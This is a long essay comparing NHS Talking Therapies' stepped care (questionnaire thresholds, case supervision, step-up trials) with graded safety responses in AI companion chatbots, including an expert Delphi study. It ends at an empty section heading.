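# Stepped care as a model for graded safety responses in AI companion chats, and where step-up thresholds fail

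## How stepped care works, and what an AI companion would have to copy

In stepped care, most patients start with the least intensive treatment likely to help them, then move to more or less intensive treatment depending on how they respond. Health services use it mainly for depression and anxiety, where far more people need help than therapists can see. NHS Talking Therapies, a national programme run by England's public health service, follows this model.

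Some designers of AI companions, chat systems that people use for ongoing emotional support or company, now propose something similar. The system does nothing special during ordinary conversation. As signs of risk grow, it checks in with the user, then shows crisis resources, and finally alerts a person. Whether this can work depends on what makes stepped care work in a clinic, and much of that is less visible than the steps. Patients fill in questionnaires at every session, and a senior clinician reviews the results with the practitioner on a fixed schedule.

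### Two principles

*Reach Out*, a training manual for supervisors in the English programme (Richards, Chellingsworth and colleagues, 2010), gives stepped care two principles. The first, which it calls least burden, is that a treatment should burden the patient and the health system as little as possible while still producing the intended result. The second, self-correction, is that the service needs a feedback mechanism, based on objective measures, for changing the intensity of treatment when the first choice turns out to be wrong.

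Self-correction is the most important part of stepped care. Any service that starts people at a low level of care will undertreat some of them, and it can justify this only if it identifies those people soon enough to help them. Without that feedback, the service is rationing care, even if it describes its approach as "least burden".

Stepped care, in the strict sense, starts people at a low level of care and relies on later reviews to move them. Stratified care uses a first assessment to choose the starting level, so some patients begin at high intensity. Richards and colleagues put the two on a continuum, with real services at various points along it.

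Triage is narrower than stepped care because it sorts people by urgency at one moment. An emergency department nurse who puts chest pain ahead of a sprained wrist is doing triage, and the job is over once each patient is in the right queue. Triage doesn't require the nurse to check on them again in four weeks. In NHS Talking Therapies, triage determines whether someone is eligible and how soon they need to be seen, and tracking their response over time comes afterwards.

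### Steps, staff and sessions

The programme grew out of two pilot projects in 2006 and went national in 2008. Until 2023 it was called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT), the name used in older documents. Its rulebook is NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018), last updated in March 2024. The programme treats adults with depression and anxiety disorders, and people can refer themselves. It is not meant to treat psychosis, bipolar disorder or eating disorders, which need a team from several professions.

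NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026) records 1.81 million referrals and 674,683 completed courses of treatment in the year to March 2026. A completed course has at least two clinical sessions, and the average was 8.6. That average combines light and intensive treatment, so it does not show how long either lasts. NHS England defers to the clinical guidelines of NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, on the right number of sessions, and tells services never to restrict sessions arbitrarily.

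Treatment happens at steps 2 and 3. At step 2, a psychological wellbeing practitioner (PWP) guides the patient through self-help material based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), leads a group, or supports the patient through an online programme. Richards and colleagues compare the PWP to a fitness trainer, who plans the exercise and monitors progress while the client does the exercise. Much of the treatment is in a workbook. In *Reach out*, the matching manual for students, Richards and Whyte (2011) use "low intensity" as a catch-all for a lower dose of technique, less contact with a worker, and delivery by telephone or internet.

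Contacts at this level are short. Under the University of Sheffield's *PWP Supervisor's Handbook* (2023), a trainee's assessment should normally last no more than 45 minutes and a treatment session no more than 35. Patient numbers are correspondingly high. In 2010, Richards and colleagues expected one PWP to complete treatment for around 250 patients a year.

At step 3, a high-intensity therapist delivers a full psychological therapy. For anxiety disorders, this is a specialised form of CBT. Patients with depression may also have a choice of other therapies, such as counselling, interpersonal therapy or couple therapy. Some sessions last 90 minutes. NHS England recommends that about 35% of the clinical workforce be PWPs and about 65% high-intensity therapists.

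The English programme combines stepped care with a good deal of stratified care, so some patients skip step 2. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and social anxiety disorder, the evidence for low-intensity treatment is weak, NICE does not recommend stepped care, and patients should go straight to specialised therapy. NHS England wants the same for more severe depression, although its own table of recommended treatments lists step 2 options for that group too. It also tells services not to make patients go through step 2 when they clearly need step 3, because this takes more therapist time in the end.

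The NHS already uses software at step 2 through digitally enabled therapy, which resembles an AI companion. Patients work through most of the material online, and the programme recorded 488,831 sessions of internet-enabled therapy in NHS England's 2025-26 figures. However, a trained clinician must assess each patient before a course begins, and a clinician supports them during it by telephone, secure message or video call.

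### What the scores mean

For every session, patients fill in the same short questionnaires, often online beforehand. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) has nine questions about symptoms of depression and is scored from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) has seven questions about anxiety and is scored from 0 to 21. The Work and Social Adjustment Scale measures how much the problem interferes with work, home and relationships. Patients with PTSD, panic disorder or one of several other conditions also complete a measure specific to that condition.

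The every-session rule addresses a problem in earlier services, which gave out questionnaires only at the start and end of treatment. Patients who left early never filled in the second set and tended to have done less well, so the services overestimated their results. If a service collects scores at every session, it can use the last one when a patient leaves early. NHS England has outcome data for 98.5% of patients who have a course of treatment.

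A score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9, or 8 or more on the GAD-7, marks a clinical case. NHS England's word for this is "caseness". A separate pair of numbers deals with change. Scores wobble from week to week for reasons that have nothing to do with recovery, so a change counts as reliable only if it reaches 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 points on the GAD-7. Four outcomes follow from these numbers:

| Outcome | Rule |
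|---|---|
| Recovery | At or above the cut-off on at least one measure at the start, below the cut-off on both at the end |
| Reliable improvement | At least one measure falls by a reliable amount, and neither rises by a reliable amount |
| Reliable recovery | Recovery and reliable improvement together |
| Reliable deterioration | At least one measure rises by a reliable amount, and neither falls by a reliable amount |

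(For conditions with their own questionnaire, that questionnaire takes the place of the GAD-7.)

Recovery and reliable improvement do not always coincide. Someone whose PHQ-9 score falls from 10 to 9, with a steady GAD-7 score of 5, counts as recovered after a one-point change. Someone whose PHQ-9 score falls from 24 to 12 has improved a great deal but does not count as recovered. NHS England finds that reliable improvement is consistently more common than recovery, since it does not require patients to finish below a set score.

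The recovery rate leaves out anyone who started below both cut-offs. If 100 people finish treatment, 10 of them started below both cut-offs and 45 recover, the rate is 45 out of 90, or 50%. Patients without a final score count as not recovered. NHS England reported a rate of 50.1% for 2025-26.

### When a patient moves

The rules for moving patients between steps are less exact than the rules for counting outcomes. NHS England asks every service to have a system of scheduled reviews, supported by session scores and supervision. After a review, a patient can move up if there is no improvement, down if a less intensive treatment has become more appropriate, or "out" if they need a different kind of help or none.

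The cut-offs are used only in deciding when to step up. A patient who has had low-intensity treatment and still meets the cut-off for caseness should get at least one full dose of high-intensity treatment within the same episode of care. For stepping down, clinicians judge whether the lighter treatment has become "more appropriate", without a set score.

A good score alone does not end treatment either. NHS England lists discharging patients as soon as they reach the recovery threshold among the practices that may make a service's figures look better without benefiting patients. A person whose PHQ-9 score has dropped to 8 may still be unable to work and may not yet have learned enough to stay well.

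Low scores can also mislead. People with social anxiety disorder sometimes avoid the situations they fear so thoroughly that their GAD-7 score falls below the cut-off even though the condition still disables them. In PTSD, fewer intrusive memories may mean that the patient is recovering or has become better at avoiding reminders, and the clinician has to find out which. The same ambiguity arises when inferring a user's state from their messages, because a user who stops mentioning a subject may be recovering or may be avoiding it.

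Guidance on suicide risk complicates any system built on risk levels. NHS England tells clinicians not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk, and not to base decisions on standard risk questions alone, because such questions are very poor predictors in isolation. Among people in contact with mental health services who die by suicide, four in five were rated "low risk" at their most recent contact. Part of that figure may reflect how many patients are rated low risk, but a service that acted only on high ratings would still have missed most of the people who died.

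NHS England wants staff to give every patient a thorough assessment and a safety plan, whatever the apparent risk, instead of relying on prediction. Staff should act on a worrying answer to a screening question, but should not treat a reassuring one as proof that the patient will be safe later. Past or current suicidal thoughts do not automatically exclude anyone from the programme. Someone with clear current plans or intent needs a more specialist service, which staff arrange by following their risk protocol.

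### Case management supervision

Weekly scores are useful only if somebody reads them. A practitioner with a large caseload will miss things and get used to patients who are not improving, so the English programme adds a second reader.

Case management supervision is a regular review of a practitioner's whole caseload by a senior clinician. Richards and colleagues set the minimum at one hour a week, one to one. PWPs have a further hour each fortnight to work on clinical skills, often in a group. In traditional supervision a therapist largely chooses which patients to talk about. Here fixed criteria make the choice, and the PWP must bring:

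- every new patient
- every patient on the caseload at least once in four weeks
- anyone whose risk is above a set level
- anyone whose questionnaire scores are above a set level, ordinarily 15 or more on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7
- anyone who is overdue for an appointment, or whom the PWP has not contacted recently
- anyone with whom the PWP wants help

The cut-offs of 10 and 8 mark who counts as a case, while a score of 15 only puts the patient on the agenda for discussion. Richards and colleagues would rather have software than the PWP choose which patients to discuss, and consider this by far the safest method. Two people then discuss the chosen patients.

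The rule about overdue patients may be the cleverest on the list, because patients who stop turning up produce no scores, and a system that reacted only to scores would miss them. Under this rule, an absence is itself a reason for review, and the PWP has to report how many times they have tried to reach the person, by what method and at what time of day.

A supervision session begins with the size of the caseload. The PWP then presents each patient's main problem, level of risk, current scores, past treatment and work with the PWP so far. For a patient at a scheduled review, the PWP adds the number of contacts, the response to treatment and the alternatives, including a step up. In the training exercise that Richards and colleagues describe, students pick 10 to 12 cases for supervision from a portfolio of at least 20, and at that rate an hour allows five or six minutes per case.

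The supervisor can agree with the PWP to carry on, try a different low-intensity treatment, move the patient to step 3, change how the PWP is managing risk, or point the patient to another service. Richards and colleagues prefer that the supervisor, rather than the PWP, enter the agreed plan in the record, then sign and date it. For trainees, the University of Sheffield states that the service supervisor has overall responsibility for the caseload, including issues of risk.

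In their 2010 guidance, Richards and colleagues assumed that risk came in levels and that a service could set a threshold between them, but NHS England now tells clinicians to stop grading risk in that way. The older rule is tolerable in supervision because the threshold only affects how soon a patient is discussed. A patient whose risk the PWP has underrated will still be discussed within four weeks. An automated system in which the risk level decides the response has no such safeguard unless somebody builds one.

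### One patient, from assessment to discharge

Ruth is an invented patient, aged 41, who refers herself with low mood. The table gives her scores at the contacts that matter.

| Contact | PHQ-9 | GAD-7 | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 14 | 11 | Guided self-help for depression; a safety plan | PWP and Ruth; the supervisor confirms it that week |
| Step 2, session 2 | 13 | 10 | Treatment continues | PWP and Ruth |
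| Step 2, session 3 | 15 | 11 | Smaller tasks, same step | Supervisor and PWP |
| Step 2, session 4 (missed; form completed online) | 17 | 13 | Telephone call the same day; new safety plan | PWP, then the supervisor |
| Step 2, session 6 (review) | 16 | 12 | Step up to CBT | PWP proposes, supervisor agrees, Ruth chooses the therapy |
| Step 3, session 10 | 8 | 6 | Treatment continues | Therapist and Ruth |
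| Step 3, session 12 | 7 | 5 | Discharge with a relapse plan | Therapist and Ruth, after supervision |

Ruth's case comes up in supervision in her first week because she is new, and again after session 3 because her PHQ-9 score has reached 15. The supervisor asks about her activity diary, which turns out to be mostly blank, and suggests easier tasks, but Ruth stays at the same step of care.

The most delicate point is the fourth session, which Ruth misses. She filled in her questionnaires online the night before, and her score on the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-harm has gone up. If nobody opens the form until the next appointment, the warning will go unread for a week. NHS England requires services to have a system for acting on such forms even when the patient doesn't attend. The PWP phones Ruth, learns that she has had passing thoughts but has no plan or intent, rewrites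 the safety plan with her, and takes the case to the supervisor.

By the review at session 6, Ruth is 2 points worse on the PHQ-9 than at assessment and 1 point worse on the GAD-7. Neither change is reliable, but she still meets the clinical threshold on both measures after a fair trial of low-intensity treatment. The PWP proposes a step up, the supervisor agrees and signs the plan, and Ruth chooses CBT over counselling. She can start soon only because managers and funders decided, long before she arrived, to employ enough therapists at step 3.

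At session 10 of CBT, the patient already counts as reliably recovered. Since assessment, her scores have fallen 6 points on the PHQ-9 and 5 on the GAD-7, and both are now below the cut-offs. The therapist continues treatment for two more sessions because she has not yet managed to go back to work.

If the only rule had been an automatic step-up at a score of 15, Ruth would have moved up at session 3, when her score was only one point higher than at the start. An automatic step-up on reliable deterioration would never have moved her, because at her worst she was only 3 points up on the PHQ-9 and 2 on the GAD-7. She moved up because a reasonable trial of treatment had not helped, and somebody had to judge that the trial had been reasonable.

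### AI companions and graded responses

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that someone uses for continuing emotional support or company. Some people use products built for this, such as Replika, and others use a general chatbot. A graded response is a set of safety responses that increase in strength, from no action, through steps such as a check-in question or a crisis line, to alerting a person. One example is the SLIP protocol, designed for an AI journaling companion.

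Stepped care moves a patient up when weeks of treatment have not worked. An AI companion that checks each message for signs of danger also starts with the lightest response and escalates when necessary, but it is doing repeated triage. A user could talk to it every night for three months, slowly getting worse, and never write a message that triggers a response. It would also miss Ruth at session 6, who was not in crisis but had flat scores and needed something else.

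It is also unclear what would count as "not responding" to a companion. Ruth was having a treatment with known effects, for a problem she and a clinician had identified, so a lack of progress was informative. Many people use companions for company, and may not be having any treatment to respond to. A designer could still track their mood, but it would be hard to decide what the companion should do if it doesn't change.

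Stepping up also works differently in a companion chat. When a PWP steps a patient up, another clinician takes over the treatment, and NHS England publishes figures on how long patients wait inside the service. A companion that displays a telephone number makes a referral without follow-up, so nobody learns whether the user rang unless the operator builds a way to find out.

Some parts of stepped care might transfer rather well. Software can reliably give out questionnaires, and it can apply a list of review criteria to a million users as easily as to fifty. A companion may also be in contact with a person every day, whereas a PWP has half an hour a week. The supervisor's weekly hour and the step 3 therapist's free appointment are harder to copy because they require people with time set aside.

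| Part | In NHS Talking Therapies | What a companion would need |
|---|---|---|
| A measure | PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at every session | A repeated score for the user's state, with a known margin of error |
| A threshold | 10 and 8 for caseness; 15 for compulsory discussion | A line that someone has tested on the people who will use the product |
| A review point | Scheduled treatment reviews; supervision of every case at least once in four weeks | A fixed date for looking back over weeks of conversation, and over silences |
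| A higher step that exists | High-intensity therapists, about 65% of the clinical workforce | A person or service that has agreed to take the user and has room |
| A way down | Step down or discharge after review, with relapse prevention | A rule for returning to ordinary conversation |
| Someone accountable | A supervisor who signs and dates the plan | A named person with the power to change the response |

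## What trials and service records show about clinical stepped care

Stepped care run by clinicians does a little better than ordinary care. It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from the stepping, because the treatments, staff training, regular questionnaires and step-up rule are usually introduced together in trials.

Ho, Yeung and colleagues (2016), in *The Efficacy and Cost-Effectiveness of Stepped Care Prevention and Treatment*, pooled randomised trials for depression and anxiety. They included only trials that began with self-help and had a rule for stepping up, and eight qualified. Four were treatment trials, with 488 patients who already had a disorder. The other four were prevention trials, with 731 participants who had milder symptoms or a history of depression. In seven of the eight, the comparison group received usual care, with no limit on which doctors or therapists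 they could see.

In the treatment trials, stepped care reduced anxiety slightly more than usual care did. The standardised mean difference, which divides the gap between two groups' average scores by the spread of the scores, was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.48). Ho and colleagues found no significant gain for depression. In the prevention trials, the odds of developing a disorder under stepped care were 0.75 times those under usual care, but the confidence interval ran from 0.41 to 1.38, so stepped care may have made no difference.

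Two reviews from 2015 that did not require self-help as the first step found more favorable results for depression. *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) reports that one found an effect size of 0.34 and the other found odds of recovery 1.31 times those under usual care. So stepped care probably has some benefit for depression too, though not a large one.

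Patients also dropped out of stepped care more often than usual care. In the prevention trials, 15.0% of stepped care patients had dropped out by the end of treatment, compared with 8.9% in usual care. In the treatment trials the figures were 19.4% and 5.0%, but only two trials reported dropout for both groups, and the difference could be due to chance. Ho and colleagues suspect that some patients lost the interest or patience to step up.

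### The step-up rules

Hardly any two of the eight trials used the same rule for moving a patient up.

| Patients | Step up if |
|---|---|
| Older people with past depression | Depression score (CES-D) above 15 |
| Residents of homes for the elderly | CES-D score improves by less than 5 points |
| Older people with mild symptoms | CES-D score of 16 or more |
| Adults at clinics in Hong Kong | CES-D score of 16 or more, or anxiety score (HADS-A) of 6 or more |
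| Adults with panic disorder or generalised anxiety | Beck Anxiety Inventory score above 11, or a fall of less than 50% |
| Outpatients with depression, anxiety or stress-related disorders | Clinician's severity rating of 3 or more |
| Primary care patients with depression or anxiety | Scores above set levels on three questionnaires at once |
| People with obsessive-compulsive disorder | Yale-Brown scale score above 13 |

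Some of these rules test whether the patient is still ill, and others test whether the treatment is working. The two kinds can give opposite results on the CES-D, where higher scores mean worse depression. If a patient's score falls from 40 to 25, a cut-off of 16 moves them up even though the self-help seems to be doing a lot of good. The 5-point rule does not. If the score falls from 18 to 15, the 5-point rule moves the patient up and the cut-off does not.

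Ho and colleagues could not determine which scale or cut-off was best because the eight trials differed in so many other ways. None of the trials compared one step-up rule with another.

Several trials also let some patients go straight to the top step. In one, patients qualified if they had psychotic symptoms, were actively suicidal, or had a family worn out by the illness. None of these criteria measures gradual improvement, and the researchers evidently did not trust the ordinary step-up rule to identify these patients.

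A later German trial based its step-up threshold on percentage improvement in symptom scores. In *Guideline-based stepped and collaborative care for patients with depression*, Härter, Watzke and colleagues (2018) randomised 49 family practices in Hamburg, 36 to stepped care and 13 to usual care. The four levels were active monitoring; books, online programmes and telephone therapy; outpatient therapy or antidepressants; and both together, in hospital if necessary. Doctors chose the starting level by severity and preference, so the model was partly stratified. They repeated the PHQ-9 at set intervals, and the protocol recommended a step up if the score had not improved by at least 20%.

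*Cost-effectiveness of guideline-based stepped and collaborative care versus treatment as usual* (Brettschneider, Heddaeus and colleagues, 2020), which analysed the same trial, gives the rule as a 20% improvement "since the last contact". Someone whose score goes from 20 to 15 and then to 13 has improved by 35% overall, but by only 13% since the last contact, so a strict reading would step up a patient who is steadily getting better. The rule is also easy to meet by chance. From a starting score of 15, it takes a fall of 3 points, half of what NHS England requires before it counts a change as reliable, so an ordinary good week could keep a patient at a step that isn't helping.

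After 12 months, PHQ-9 scores had fallen 2.4 points more in the stepped care group than in usual care, and 20.2% of stepped care patients were in remission, compared with 7.1% in usual care. But stepped care practices also got training, a network of therapists and an online list of free treatment places, and any of these could account for the result. Fourteen of the 36 stepped care practices never recruited a patient, compared with one of the 13 usual care practices, and many doctors blamed the paperwork. About 40% of patients had no 12-month data. Brettschneider and colleagues found no evidence that the model was cost-effective. It cost about €5,000 more per patient, with wide uncertainty, for a gain equivalent to roughly three days of full health.

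### Starting light or sorting patients first

In England the live argument is about where patients should begin. Two studies give opposite answers, at least on first reading.

*Impact of a progressive stepped care approach* (Boyd, Baker and Reilly, 2019) reports on a large service in north-east England where assessors at first sent anyone whose problems they judged severe or complex straight to step 3. By the end of the first year, step 3 had very long waiting lists and step 2 had spare capacity, so the service switched to starting nearly everyone at low intensity. This included some people with PTSD or social anxiety, despite the national guidance on those conditions. The share of patients starting at step 3 fell from 23% to 7.6%.

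Boyd and colleagues compared 3,932 patients from year 2, before the change, with 4,646 from year 4. Recovery rose from 40% to 49%. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of recovery were 1.53 times higher in year 4. The paper's summary describes patients as 1.5 times more likely to recover, which overstates the gain. Odds are the number of patients who recover divided by the number who don't, and the recovery rate in year 4 was only about 1.2 times the rate in year 2. Recovery also improved among patients who started with severe depression, the group that supposedly needs intensive therapy from the start.

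In a trial at four services in northern England, Delgadillo and colleagues randomised the 30 practitioners who assessed patients, so that none of them had to switch between two methods. In the stepped care group, practitioners followed the usual guidelines and sent most patients to low-intensity treatment first. In the stratified group, a computer program predicted each patient's chance of recovery from questionnaire scores, personality traits, employment and ethnicity. It recommended high-intensity therapy for patients with a poor outlook and for conditions such as PTSD. Practitioner and patient made the final choice together.

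Of 951 patients, 802 had PHQ-9 scores high enough for the main analysis, which measured reliable recovery on the PHQ-9 alone. The recovery rate was 52.3% in the stratified group and 45.1% in stepped care, an odds ratio of 1.40 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.87). Anxiety outcomes did not differ significantly. Stratified care cost £104.50 more per patient.

Delgadillo and colleagues expected the benefit of stratified care to come from complex cases, who would get intensive therapy sooner. But only the less complex patients did significantly better than in stepped care (58.3% against 48.3%, compared with 39.4% against 33.8% for complex cases). The program had marked only 160 of the 583 patients in the stratified group as complex, yet 332 received high-intensity therapy, almost twice the proportion in the stepped care group. Delgadillo and colleagues raise the possibility that the matching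 did very little, and that patients did better because more of them got high-intensity therapy.

The simplest way to reconcile the two studies is that Boyd and colleagues compared two different years, and other things change between years. *Improvement in IAPT outcomes over time* reports that results improved yearly across a group of London services, and a service following that trend would look better in year 4 however it used its steps. Boyd and colleagues reply that their service was losing staff and relying on trainees over the same period, which should have worsened results. That is a fair point, but it doesn't replace a control group. They also adjusted for the reason each patient left treatment. Because that reason is partly a result of the treatment, adjusting for it can distort the comparison. Randomisation avoids most of these problems, so the trial is the better guide to the choice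 facing a single patient.

The queue is the other difference, and I would not dismiss the older study because of it.

In Boyd's service, step 3 was overloaded, and sending people to step 2 got them treated. In the trial, 15 practitioners sent more patients to step 3 while their colleagues referred patients as before, so the waiting lists probably changed little. If every practitioner in a service sent more patients to step 3 without extra therapists, the lists would grow, and some of the benefit might be lost.

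In both studies, the group that got more treatment did better. In the trial, stratified patients had an average of 7.1 sessions, compared with 5.8 for stepped care patients. Boyd's figures work out at about 6.8 sessions per patient in year 2 and 7.3 in year 4, partly because the share of patients who had low-intensity and then high-intensity treatment rose from 12.3% to 23.4%.

*Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)* compared local areas across England using public data for 2015–16. Recovery rates were low in areas where more patients had only low-intensity treatment, and highest where more patients had both low- and high-intensity treatment. This correlation between areas can't show what would help a particular person, but it suggests that a low-intensity first step needs a second step that patients actually reach.

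### How often patients step up

Services that follow the same national model differ widely in their mix of low- and high-intensity treatment. *Delivering stepped care*, an analysis of 7,698 referrals to four NHS sites, found that one site delivered 22 low-intensity treatments for every high-intensity one, while another delivered half as many low-intensity treatments as high-intensity ones.

Step-up rates vary just as much, although some of the variation comes from differences in how studies count moves between steps. *The Role of Practice Research Networks (PRN)* (Lucock, Barkham and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier study's finding that a median of 28% of patients moved up to step 3 in the English programme's first year. *Determinants of patient-reported outcome trajectories and symptomatic recovery* reports that 33.1% of 28,810 patients at two NHS trusts in 2018 moved either up or down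 during treatment.

*Data-Driven Exploration of National Health Service Talking Therapies Care Pathways* (Yardley, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found far lower rates. It reconstructed the routes of 57,991 referrals to two services between June 2019 and June 2021. Only 3.3% of referrals at one site and 4.2% at the other went from low to high intensity. Most people referred never completed a course of treatment, but even relative to the number who did, the rates were only roughly 8% and 10%. Some services may also close a patient's record and open a new one at the higher step, which would hide the move. Even so, on the most common routes, more than five times as many patients went straight to high-intensity treatment as stepped up to it.

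### Lay health workers in Nigeria

Stepped care does not always need specialists at the first step. *Effect of a stepped-care intervention delivered by lay health workers* (Gureje, Oladeji and colleagues, 2019) reports the STEPCARE trial in Ibadan, Nigeria, a country with about one psychiatrist for every million people. The trial randomised 35 primary care clinics and enrolled 1,178 patients with a PHQ-9 score of 11 or more. "Lay" is slightly misleading, because the staff were nurses and community health workers with two or three years of professional training, though they were not mental health specialists.

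Staff in the stepped care clinics had six days of training and offered eight sessions of problem-solving therapy, then repeated the PHQ-9. If a patient still scored 11 or more, or more than half the starting score, a doctor reviewed the case and the patient went on to extra sessions, with or without an antidepressant. A psychiatrist discussed the case of anyone who still did not improve. Doctors advised staff by mobile phone whenever needed.

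In the stepped care clinics, the average PHQ-9 score fell from 13.7 to 3.6 in a year, and 76% of patients were in remission. The remission rate was 77% in the comparison clinics, where staff had two days of training in a World Health Organization treatment guide and could offer counselling or antidepressants as they saw fit. Comparison staff prescribed antidepressants to 32% of patients, against 12% in the stepped care clinics, and Gureje and colleagues think this may have made up for the less intensive therapy. The trial had no untreated group, so we can't tell how many patients would have recovered anyway.

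The trial supports using trained non-specialists much more than it supports stepping, because patients rarely used the upper steps. About a fifth of the stepped care patients had extra sessions, six started an antidepressant because therapy had not worked, and none saw a psychiatrist.

These health workers are also a poor comparison for an unsupervised AI companion. They had to pass a competence test, which three of the 39 trainees failed. Research supervisors sat in on 205 sessions and rated 89% of them as adequate. The health workers could also prescribe and could phone a doctor.

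### Late step-ups, waiting lists and drop-out

Some of the clearest evidence on what happens after a step up comes from *Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies* (Thew, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), which studied a way to avoid stepping patients up. Ten therapists trained in both low- and high-intensity therapy treated 43 patients, moving between the two as needed. The study compared these patients with 171 similar ones who had the usual low-intensity treatment followed by high-intensity treatment.

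The usual sequence took an average of 15.5 sessions over 269 days, and 44.7% of patients reliably recovered. Weekly sessions would have taken less than four months instead of almost nine. Partway through, patients typically had to wait, then start again with a new therapist who needed to assess them and win their trust.

Blended treatment took 11.2 sessions over 148 days, and 54.1% of patients reliably recovered. With so few patients and no randomisation, the difference in recovery could be chance, but the difference in time is harder to dismiss. The comparison may make the usual sequence look better than it is, because it included only people who had stayed long enough to reach a high-intensity session.

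Thew and colleagues drew a second comparison group from everyone who had started one-to-one low-intensity treatment, including those who did not finish. In that group, 43.6% dropped out, compared with 22.9% in blended treatment, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they repeated the analysis with more matches. In Delgadillo's trial, about 31% dropped out in both groups, so sending more patients to intensive therapy made little difference to drop-out.

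Many patients leave before treatment begins. At the larger of Yardley's two sites, services discharged 24% of the patients assigned to step 2 and 32% of those assigned to step 3 before they received the intended treatment. The table gives the median total wait, in weeks, for patients who started treatment and for those who left while on the waiting list.

| Route | Larger site | Smaller site |
|---|---|---|
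| Started step 2 | 13.3 | 8.1 |
| Left the step 2 waiting list | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Started step 3 | 34.0 | 21.0 |
| Left the step 3 waiting list | 41.9 | 26.8 |

People who left had waited longer in every case. This suggests that long waits make people give up, though some of the difference could arise because services take weeks to close the records of people who have already left. The gap was widest among patients at the larger site who had finished step 2 and were waiting for step 3, where those who left had waited 11.4 weeks longer than those who got their therapy.

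None of these studies counts the patients who tried the low-intensity treatment, did not improve and left before anyone moved them up, though this would be the most useful number for judging stepped care. English services could probably calculate it, since they collect scores at every session. Until somebody does, drop-out figures will combine people who stopped coming because they felt better with people who left without improving.

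Supervised programmes can also step patients up late. Gureje and colleagues cite research suggesting that 60–70% of the improvement from cognitive behavioural therapy for depression comes in the first four weeks. If so, a patient whose scores are flat after a month may already have had most of the benefit the therapy can give, yet the Nigerian protocol scheduled the step-up decision after the eighth session.

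Deciding earlier would still require a cutoff, and the three PHQ-9 rules from England, Germany and Nigeria differ widely. The table shows how far two patients' scores must fall under each rule to avoid a step up. It uses the PHQ-9 alone and measures the German rule's 20% from the start of treatment.

| Rule | Starting score 12 | Starting score 24 |
|---|---|---|
| England: step up if still at 10 or more | Down to 9 | Down to 9 |
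| Germany: step up if the fall is under 20% | Down to 9 | Down to 19 |
| Nigeria: step up if at 11 or more, or above half the starting score | Down to 6 | Down to 10 |

A patient whose score goes from 24 to 15 would stay at the same step in Hamburg but move up a step in England or Ibadan. One whose score goes from 12 to 8 would move up only in Ibadan. Ho and colleagues advise choosing a cut-off from studies of how accurately a questionnaire identifies people who are ill, then adjusting it for the patients being treated. The developer of a companion that infers mood from chat messages can't use those studies to set a cut-off, because they tested answers to a fixed set of questions.

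## Which response fits which disclosure: expert judgment and tests of chatbots

An AI companion usually has only what the user types, so someone has to decide which remarks matter and how the system should respond to each. One research team asked a panel of experts to make those decisions. Several other teams have tested whether chatbots respond suitably to worrying disclosures.

### What the experts chose

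*Identifying critical areas for safer mental health chatbot interactions* (Bolpagni, Fietta and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The researchers invited 336 people in October 2024. Fifty-two took part in the first round, and 39 of them completed the second. Nearly all were in Italy, about nine in ten were clinical psychologists, and almost two-thirds had five years' experience or less. The Italian Ministry of Health funded the work.

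The panel began with 14 areas of concern that the researchers had drawn from earlier work on triage and detecting distress in text. The experts rated each area's relevance, ranked the areas by severity and suggested changes. An area stayed on the list only if at least 70% of the panel rated it relevant and the ratings did not vary much.

In the second round, the experts also chose the minimum necessary response to each area from a six-level scale, which ran from listening with empathy to giving contact details for crisis services. The levels in between included self-help techniques and a suggestion to contact a mental health professional. For each area, the researchers used the level that the experts chose most often.

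| Minimum response | Areas of concern, with severity rank |
|---|---|
| Give emergency contact details | Suicidal ideation (1); suicidal intention and attempts (2); harassment and physical, sexual or psychological abuse (11) |
| Suggest a mental health professional | Psychotic symptoms (3); aggression or violence towards others (4); self-harm (6); eating disorders (7); bullying (8); depressive symptoms (9); substance addiction (12); post-traumatic stress symptoms (13); behavioural addictions (14) |
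| Offer self-help techniques | Anxious symptoms (10) |
| Listen with empathy | Isolation and lack of social support (5) |

The panel used only four of the six levels and placed nine of the 14 areas at the same one. Even the highest level leaves it to the user to make contact, and no level involves alerting a person.

More severe disclosures don't always get stronger responses either. Isolation ranks fifth in severity but gets the lightest response, while abuse ranks eleventh and gets the strongest. Bolpagni and colleagues think this is reasonable, since a chatbot can help with loneliness by listening. But developers can't use the severity ranking alone to choose a response.

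The paper contradicts itself about psychosis. It reports that the panel dropped "Psychotic symptoms (hallucinations and delusions)" because a chatbot can't reliably detect a distorted sense of reality from text, yet its results table ranks psychotic symptoms third. This is most likely a labelling mistake. After the first round, the researchers split psychosis into two areas, "psychotic symptoms" and "sensory alterations (hallucinations and delusions)". The changes they describe would have brought the list to 21 areas, of which the panel removed seven. That leaves 14 only if one of the two psychosis areas stayed on the list. A developer would still have a problem, because the reason for dropping one area applies equally to the other.

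### A map from topics to responses

Bolpagni and colleagues base their framework on both triage and stepped care, but their final list matches topics to responses without including any way to monitor a person's progress. This makes it a form of triage that uses a range of responses taken from stepped care.

Suppose a user describes symptoms of anxiety and the companion offers a relaxation exercise. The user does the exercise every day for two months without benefit, then describes the same symptoms again. Under the list, the companion would offer the same exercise, because the list doesn't account for what the user has already tried.

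The list also sorts disclosures by topic much more than by severity. "Depressive symptoms" covers people with PHQ-9 scores of 6 and 26, and both get a suggestion to contact a professional. The experts did separate suicidal thoughts from suicidal intention, a distinction that matters a great deal in a clinic, but they assigned both the same response. Under this list, Ruth, the invented patient who had passing thoughts of death but no plan, would have received crisis contact details. Her practitioner instead phoned her, asked what she meant and kept her in treatment.

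The panel chose minimum responses, so the list does not stop a companion from responding too strongly. Bolpagni and colleagues suspect that their panel, mostly clinicians, may have leaned towards human referral because clinicians can see new technology as a challenge to their role.

They also did not test whether software can tell the areas apart. The difference between self-harm and a suicide attempt often lies in an intention that the user never states.

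### Three kinds of failure

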